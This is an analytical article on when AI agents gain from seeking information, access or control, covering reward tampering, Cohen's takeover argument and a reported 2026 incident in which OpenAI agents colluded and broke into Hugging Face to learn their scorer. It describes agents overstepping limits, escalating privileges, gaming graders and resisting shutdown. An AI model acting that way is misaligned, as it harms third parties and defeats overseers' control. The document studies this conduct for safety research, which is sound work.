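Another approach is to limit how many actions the agent can take. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated business tasks, such as managing stock, in which the agent has to discover hidden facts like the demand for each product. Each lookup takes a turn that the agent could have used for a decision. Training raised a model's average score from 0.20 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a simple default policy and 1 is the best possible result with full information. This shows that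 models can learn to do well when looking and acting draw on the same limited turns, though the score doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from better probing.

Designers can also discount the benefit of information because the agent gets that benefit only after a delay. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), an agent trained this way explored more at first and then leveled off, which suggests it had learned to explore only when needed.

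Telling a model to use fewer tools works less well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such prompts reduce necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, and that accuracy suffers most on hard tasks. Asking models to reason before deciding helped somewhat, but Llama-3.3-70B then often described a call without making it, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

A penalty on probing can also push an agent back into the original trap. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help. In the two-arm game, a skilled agent should still probe under an extra penalty of 0.5, since it expects 5.65 with the probe and 5 without it. But the skill an agent needs to benefit from probing rises from 0.74 to 0.86, so a beginner is more likely to give up on it. Zeng and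 colleagues added their penalty only after the models had learned to use the tool.

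## When finding out requires access, resources or control

An agent can learn about the unknown arm by pulling it, but other facts are harder to reach. The answer may be in a locked file, or the agent may need a device or somebody's permission to see it. The agent then has to change something in the world before it can learn the answer, and that change can remain after the agent has learned it.

### Four ways to find out

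In the monitored decision processes that Kazemipour and colleagues study, the environment produces rewards and a separate process, the monitor, controls whether the agent sees them. The monitor has its own states, which the agent can influence. Rewards may become visible only after the agent presses a button, while it carries a certain item, or in places with sensors. Parisi and colleagues add that the agent could use a measuring device or ask a human expert. The monitor's state might then include the device's battery level or the expert's location.

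These examples mix several acts that have different consequences:

- Observing what is open, such as a sign on the agent's route.
- Paying for one observation, such as a single question to an expert. The agent gets one answer and has to pay again for the next.
- Acquiring lasting access, such as a key, a password or a device. The agent pays once and can look again later.
- Changing the thing observed, for instance by editing a file or covering a sensor.

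Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. The agent's return also includes the rewards it doesn't see, so pressing the button helps the agent only by giving it information.

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. In one example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it never finds out which is on the left. An optimistic agent would keep trying to see that reward forever. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm tries hard to see every reward, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen, so it stops searching and settles for the gold, even though the treasure may be there.

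### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent would gain from observing or influencing a variable. Such a diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the return) and any other relevant variables. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means the agent knows the variable when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop.

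For a two-arm game that lasts one round, the diagram is

```
pull ──→ payment ←── arm quality
```

No arrow leads from the arm's quality to the pull, because the agent doesn't know the quality. Everitt and colleagues define three quantities for a variable X in such a diagram.

The value of information about a variable X is how much the best expected return rises when we add an arrow from X to the decision. For the arm's quality, it is 0.15, as before. The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the new arrow would complete a loop.

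The value of control of X is how much the best expected return would rise if the agent could also choose the rule that determines X. The arm's quality also has a positive value of control, because the agent would do better if it could make the arm good. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. A variable can therefore have a positive value of control even if the agent will not try to influence it.

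An instrumental control incentive exists only if influencing X is both useful and possible. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose d, and let U(X_d) be the return if X took that value while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. With *o* for what the agent observes, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

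The agent has an incentive to control X if choosing its effect on X separately from its other effects would matter. It has no such incentive for an arm's quality, because pulling an arm doesn't change how good it is.

One can test for all three without knowing any probabilities or payments, just by following the arrows:

- For value of information, X must still carry information about a part of the return that the decision can affect, once one takes into account everything else the agent knows.
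- For value of control, arrows must lead from X to the return, after one deletes any arrows that bring the agent useless information.
- For an instrumental control incentive, arrows must lead from the decision to X and on from X to the return.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates such tests with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The program sees a step count from a fitness tracker. Knowing the person's physical activity, which it can't see, would improve its recommendations, but an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would not.

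A diagram that fails a graphical criterion rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but passing shows only that some set of numbers would create it. For example, the 60%-accurate test of the arm passes because its result depends on the arm's quality, yet it was worth nothing at the agent's prior of 0.3. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, so they can't distinguish a gain of 0.35 from one of 150.

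### Adding a locked record

Now suppose that a locked record states whether the unknown arm is good, and the agent can open it before it chooses an arm.

```
open the record? ──→ what the agent reads ──→ pull ──→ payment
                              ↑                           ↑
                         arm quality ─────────────────────┘
```

The diagram omits the price of opening the record and the agent's memory of having opened it. What the agent reads has value of information for the pull. It also carries an instrumental control incentive for the earlier decision whether to open the record, because arrows lead from that decision, through what the agent reads and the pull, to the payment. The agent now has a reason to get access, though it still has no way to change the arm.

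Both can hold for the same variable only because there are two decisions. The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers a single decision, so to apply it, one can fix the agent's rule for the pull in advance and treat the pull as an ordinary variable.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that, to assess the value of information when there are several decisions, one should delete useless information arrows repeatedly, because deleting one can make another useless. Suppose a note tells the agent which key opens a box, and the box's contents have nothing to do with the arms. After one deletes the arrow from the contents to the pull, the choice of key no longer affects the payment, so the note is useless too.

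Their proof requires the diagram to be soluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) explains this as a condition on memory. When the agent makes a decision, it must know everything from earlier decisions and observations that is relevant to that decision. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition, but one that forgets may not.

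### Access for information and access for control

An agent may want to influence a variable either to get better information or because of the variable's other effects. In the fitness example, updating the tracker's firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the program's advice, while getting the person to exercise more would improve their fitness directly. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the arrows from the variable to the return pass through the agent's decision.

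The same distinction applies to the locked record. If the arm determines the payments, the agent gains nothing by falsifying the record and may mislead itself. But if a program calculates the payments from the record, the record directly affects the return, and the agent can gain by editing it. A grader's file can be either kind of record. An account that lets the agent read the file may also let it edit the file, so access acquired for information can create an opportunity for control.

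Control can be worth much more than information. Over 10 rounds, even an agent that knows the arm's quality averages only 6.5, because the arm is bad 70% of the time. An agent that could make the arm good, or make the payment counter register 1 every round, would get 10. If the agent sees no payments until the end, it earns 5 by playing safe, so information is worth at most 1.5 and control is worth 5. If it sees each payment, it can average 6.15, so information is worth at most 0.35 and control is worth 3.85.

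Designers can remove an instrumental control incentive by breaking the causal path from the agent's decision to the variable or from the variable to the reward. For example, an algorithm that recommends posts to maximize clicks may gain by showing content that makes the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user no longer increases its reward.

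A question-answering system poses a similar problem if its predictions can make themselves come true. For example, investors might panic when it predicts that a company will fail, and their panic could cause the failure. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin to decide whether people read each answer. The system gets a reward of 0 if they read it and a reward based on accuracy if nobody does, so it can't gain reward by influencing the world through its answers.

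*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes current-RF optimization for an agent that could rewrite its own reward function. The agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards.

These remedies work only if the diagram includes every path the agent could use. Everitt and colleagues note that people have made Super Mario run arbitrary code just by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram based on the game's official rules would have no arrow from those moves to the score counter.

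### What a key is worth

An agent in a 10-round trial should give up at most 0.35 to open the record if it can test the arm itself, and at most 1.5 if feedback is hidden. A key may be worth more because the agent can use it again. If the key opens the records in M independent trials, each with a new unknown arm, it is worth up to 0.35M or 1.5M, respectively, to an agent whose return counts all M trials without discounting.

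An agent whose return ends with the current trial would still pay no more than 0.35 or 1.5. Ordinary meta-training, which scores each trial separately, produces this kind of agent. The agent may still acquire a reusable key if that is the cheapest way to read today's record, but it won't pay extra for being able to use it tomorrow. If later trials count at a discount δ, the value of one record is multiplied by

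1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(M−1)

With δ = 0.6 this is never more than 2.5, however many trials there are.

The price of other sources matters as well. If the agent can buy single looks at a price f, and one record is worth v, a key for M trials is worth

M × min(f, v)

The table compares these cases for a 10-round game.

| What the agent can buy | It can test the arm | Feedback is hidden |
|---|---|---|
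| One look at one record | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| A key for 20 trials, if only the current trial counts | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| A key for 20 trials, if all of them count | 7 | 30 |
| The same key, if single looks are also for sale at 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

An agent will therefore give up more reward for access when testing is blocked, and less when it can get the information from a legitimate source at a small loss of reward. When feedback is hidden, letting the agent give up 0.2 reward for each look reduces the value of the key from 30 to 4.

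Being able to reuse a key makes it more valuable only if there are new things to find out. If all 20 trials had the same unknown arm, the agent would need to look only once, and the key would be worth no more than that look. Longer trials also make the key more valuable if the agent can't test the arm.

The agent also has to expect to lose little reward by gaining access. Suppose that opening the record is forbidden and that the agent loses 10 only if it is caught. When feedback is hidden and only one trial counts, this risk deters the agent if it expects to be caught more than 15% of the time. A single penalty of 10 wouldn't deter it from taking the 20-trial key, worth 30, even if it were certain to be caught. These calculations use the penalties the agent learned to expect in training. A penalty has no effect if it arrives after the period counted in the agent's return, so a short horizon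 weakens the deterrent as well as making a key less valuable.

Finally, the agent's possible actions must include some way to get the key. If they don't, the answer is still worth 1.5 to the agent, but the agent can't get it. A new tool can give the agent a way to get the key even if its reward stays the same.

Learning algorithms can already find such paths in small environments. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm outperformed an earlier one in more than 48 benchmarks, and it learned faster when it was given a model of the monitor in advance. The results show that the algorithm can use paths to feedback that its designers built into the environments, but not whether it would find one they had missed.

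### Testing where reward comes from

An agent may not know where its reward comes from. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares an agent that raises its observed reward with a delusion box to a rat in a 1954 experiment, which pushed a bar to send current into the reward center of its own brain. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover such an option by experiment. Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

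In a thought experiment, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera records. The agent can find out which by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward will then match the number on the paper.

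Cohen lists six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. The experiment costs it relatively little.
5. Its possible actions include some way to gain enough power to secure its reward.
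6. If it is much more capable than its human opponents, it can probably beat them in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four, the agent carries out the experiment. The case for doing so is an ordinary value-of-information calculation. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability *p*, and that if the hypothesis is true, interfering with the camera would add *g* to each of N later rewards. An experiment that costs *c* is then worthwhile if

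pgN > c

If *p* is one in a billion and five rewards remain, the left side is at most five billionths. If *p* = 0.01, *g* = 0.5 and N = 10,000, it is 50.

Under the last two assumptions, the experiment leads to a takeover. People would object to an agent that covered its camera, and they would probably turn it off. To keep its reward at the maximum for a long time, the agent would have to stop them. It would also keep using resources to protect its reward, because even a tiny increase in the chance of keeping it raises the expected return. Cohen gives the example of defenses against a comet. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

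#### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to guess what earns points in each game, test its guesses and use what it learns. This is a meta-RL problem. Cohen accepts that an agent built for a narrow task may not need to reason this way.

Critics object that reward in training selects or changes a policy, but the resulting policy needn't represent reward or try to get it. Alex Turner makes this case in "Reward is not the optimization target". The interviewers compare training to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where the dogs get better at the task without learning that there was a contest. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their goal.

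Cohen replies that an agent in a new game must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could be far better than people at maximizing reward without trying to. Evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people actually lead, whereas a training program with a model of the world can also train a policy on simulated situations, so it could prepare the policy for opportunities that have never occurred.

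The reply fits some agents better than others. RL² receives its reward as an input at every step, so it observes something like the score. But the number it receives may be separate from the number the training program adds up. If tampering changes both, training will reinforce any tampering the agent tries. If it changes only the number the agent receives, the agent makes its own evidence less reliable, and training will discourage the tampering.

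If no training task allowed tampering, the argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behavior doesn't predict what the agent will do when it can tamper. The first two assumptions would have to hold for some other reason, such as the imagined practice that Cohen describes or knowledge from earlier training.

There is some evidence that models can act on beliefs about how they are scored. The late o3 checkpoint did so in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would interfere with a grader.

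#### Whether the agent would run the experiment

Trained agents often fail to run worthwhile experiments, as RL² did when one arm offered a sure reward. Cohen thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that plan rationally unless designers take special care, but doesn't regard this as inevitable and has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way. One alternative is a pessimistic agent, which considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst of them. At least one model will usually predict a bad result for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, so the agent avoids radical changes.

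The third assumption fails for a program that plays only chess. "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and people who could be influenced through moves on the board. The camera hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work.

Designers could try to teach the agent that covering the camera doesn't count, by pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This makes the camera hypothesis a little more complicated but doesn't refute it. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether many such complications could make an agent ignore the hypothesis altogether.

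An agent could also settle on the wrong hypothesis and never test it. Suppose the goal in a video game is to reach a star, which is always on the right in training. The agent may learn to go right and keep doing so after the star has moved. Cohen expects more capable agents to notice that the reward has stopped and try something else, but they can do this only if they still see rewards after training.

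With a short horizon, the agent gives up relatively more by experimenting, because the experiment takes up a larger share of the time that counts. But an agent that cares only about the next hour might still gain by stopping the clock that ends the hour. Cohen therefore suggests judging whether a horizon is safe by how long it would take the agent to stop the clock.

#### Whether the agent could secure its reward

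Physical isolation could make the fifth assumption false. In a design Cohen describes, an operator sits with the agent in a sealed room, asks it questions and rewards its answers. The agent stops accumulating reward before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can raise its return. The agent could still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving the room.

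One of the interviewers suggests that an agent able to take over the world could more easily change its own memory so that it always registers the maximum reward. Cohen replies that people could still shut the agent down, so the change would help in the long run only if the agent also prevented them from doing that.

Other AI systems might not prevent this. If they also want to secure their own rewards, a more advanced agent could offer to secure those rewards for them if they don't interfere. The interviewers point out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world. Cohen agrees that it is hard, but doesn't expect a balance between two rival systems to last, because either could gain a decisive advantage, for example by winning people's trust. These replies depend on the agents being far more capable than people.

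Cohen doubts that weaker agents would tamper on a smaller scale, because people would notice and shut them down. That reasoning applies to agents with long horizons, but an agent whose return ends with the current trial loses nothing if someone shuts it down afterward. It only needs to reach the scoring system and change its score before the trial ends, which takes much less power than defending a camera forever.

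## A 2026 case: agents that broke in to learn how they were scored

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test, and most of them wrote that they wanted to find out how it would score them. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their findings can be used to check how closely the agents behaved like the theory's Bayes-optimal agents.

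### An impossible test with a hidden score

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

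OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a channel where they could leave messages for each other, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the channel worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without using the flaw. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the record would show this. They had no ordinary way to test whether the scorer read the record, because a run ended when the agent submitted an answer.

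### What the agents wrote

The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and tag every motive they found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
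| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had an average of 3.7 tags, and at least 86 agents had both of the two most common tags. The classifier also assigned each agent one primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

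These two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal either a solution or what the scorer accepts. This may be why accounts of the incident differ. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the detailed reports, describes the goal as stealing solutions. *Deviant Machines* (2026) cites a similar conclusion from Hugging Face's forensic analysis, but argues that the evidence doesn't point to a single motive. OpenAI also calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but reports that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the right flag. An agent that has the right flag gains little from finding it again, and many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Learning what the scorer accepts is therefore more likely to have been the main motive.

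The exact counts are less reliable. Greenblatt and the METR researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read the agents' records, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The sample contains only agents that joined the attack, so it can't show whether those that stayed out were less interested in the scorer. Nearly all the data came from one week, July 7 to 13. An agent's written reasons also may not be what caused its actions.

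### The case for a calculated search

Several features of the incident fit an agent that seeks information to earn reward later. Honest work on an impossible task earned nothing, and the main thing the agents didn't know was what the scorer would accept. They also got no feedback on their score during the run, and in the two-arm game, outside information was worth most when the agent couldn't learn from ordinary feedback.

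Suppose that passing the test earns 1 and that an agent already has the right flag. It believes with probability π that the scorer checks how it got the flag. If it submits now, it earns 1 − π on average. If the attack has a probability *s* of giving it a way past the check, its average rises to

1 − π + πs

With π = 0.9 and *s* = 0.05, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.145. An agent that expects no penalty for attacking should therefore attack, even though it will probably fail.

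Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, develops a fuller model of many interchangeable agents that respond to the same public information. In this model, nobody attacks unless π is above

η / (η + K)

where η is the danger the agents see in attacking, and K measures how far a single attacker and the group can alter the record that they expect the scorer to read. If η and K are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If K is four times η, it is 0.2. In Graber's account, each discovery that an agent posted lowered the threshold, so agents with weaker beliefs in the check joined too. This fits the timing of the attack. After one agent posted a working way to get data from Hugging Face, participation among agents on the channel rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%.

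The fit is only moderate evidence that the agents calculated anything. The first version of Graber's model didn't match the record, and later versions added features to explain the mismatches. The model also leaves out the few agents that made the discoveries.

One agent's notes are more direct evidence. The agent had planned a risky experiment on the scorer, but dropped it after estimating that the result would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own task might be over 20%. A Bayes-optimal agent would make the same comparison, although this agent's figures were rough guesses.

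### Joining without a plan

Many agents made no such comparison. Greenblatt reports that they often had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. A vague hope can justify a probe if the agent expects to lose very little. But an agent that has the right flag and no way past the check will submit that flag whatever it learns about the scorer, so the information has no value to it.

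Graber also points out that most agents sought information about the scorer, not a way to defeat it. The information could help only when combined with the group's other projects, which aimed to make cheating look legitimate. By July 13, the investigators had seen no sign that those projects could clear the record of a poisoned agent.

OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help them pass their tasks and instead collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. A Bayes-optimal agent would collect these only if their later use counted toward its return.

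Copying is another possible explanation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied a different incident in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. In June 2026, thousands of agents used a public wiki to help each other pass a timed test. Three simple models, each with one adjustable parameter, assumed that agents copied whatever they saw and reproduced most of the group's structure, including how many agents met on each page. Agents in the Hugging Face attack may also have joined by copying, since some took up work already under way without much thought about whether it would help them.

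A sudden rush to join could come from copying or from many agents reacting separately to the same news. As a partial test, Graber suggests checking whether agents that received assignments from a coordinator joined sooner than similar agents that didn't. The published data don't show which agents received assignments, so outsiders can't run this test yet.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn. Coordinators looked for agents that were running out of time and asked them to try experiments that would probably make them fail. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

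An agent that maximized only its own score would have refused the experiment, because it wouldn't be there to use the result. If it had a 1% chance of passing, the experiment would lower its expected score by 0.01 and gain it nothing. Believing it was poisoned would make that loss smaller but still give it no reason to accept the loss.

The sacrifice makes sense if the agent's return also includes other agents' scores. Suppose the experiment raises the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others. Their expected total then rises by 3, far more than the 0.01 the agent gives up. The other agents' runs make the experiment more valuable, just as later trials made a reusable key more valuable.

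Almost any behavior can look optimal if the return is chosen afterward, so this explanation needs separate support. The agents often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, which is some evidence for it. OpenAI also trains its models to work together on shared tasks, and believes that the unauthorized cooperation grew out of this training. But only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample had a tag for helping others, so helping was probably not the main reason for joining the attack.

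### A false belief and a bad decision

OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check that the agents suspected. It accepted a flag regardless of how an agent had obtained it, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first day, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Their belief was still reasonable. As Graber points out, the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes such a check, which an agent passes only if it has the right flag and a second model concludes that it used the intended flaw. The agents had understood the paper but wrongly assumed that OpenAI was running the same scorer. A careful Bayesian would have allowed for a different one. Some agents may have been too sure, since they described the scorer to each other as "STRICT_CAUSAL". With no feedback to correct them, they could keep this mistaken belief for days.

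Whether a decision is Bayes-optimal depends on what the agent had reason to believe at the time. The missing check explains why the attack was useless, but it isn't evidence that the agents chose badly by their own standards. Many agents joined without considering what they would do with the information, which is stronger evidence that they chose badly.

The decision to attack Hugging Face was bad by the agents' developers' standards, whatever the scorer did. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". In the calculation above, harm to another company affects the decision only if the agent expects it to lower its return, so an agent with accurate beliefs and perfect calculations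 could still attack.

Correcting the false belief would have removed this motive for the attack, because at π = 0 the gain πs is zero. But the agents could then have submitted their flags and passed by cheating. Graders could also give credit for reporting that a task is broken. If an accurate report earned 0.5, it would be a better choice than the attack, worth 0.145 in the example. OpenAI says it is making more use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

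### What training had rewarded

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI looked at this itself and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some of this probing earned reward. In one such case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent searched its surroundings, gained privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and changed the time.

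An agent trained this way could learn to probe whenever it gets stuck, much as models learned to make unnecessary tool calls when training didn't penalize those calls. It might probe because it estimates that the information is worth getting, or out of a habit that persists even when the information is useless. OpenAI's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a trend over one training run can't show how much the rewards contributed to the attack.

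Two other findings fit both interpretations. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to use the message channel. They had more time to benefit from information, but also more time to come across the channel by chance. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A Bayes-optimal agent would react this way if it treated the instructions as evidence about what earns reward, but so would a model that had simply learned to follow them.

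Other researchers have reproduced only the beginning of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that couldn't finish a task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. In one control condition, none of the 70 agents did so. The experiment didn't test why agents would go on to attack another company.

A more decisive test would vary whether the information could help the agent and check whether the agent still tried to get it. METR has called for outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved in such incidents and study the effect of removing parts of their training data. Researchers can't yet do this with the model that mattered most in this case, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and closed it to them.
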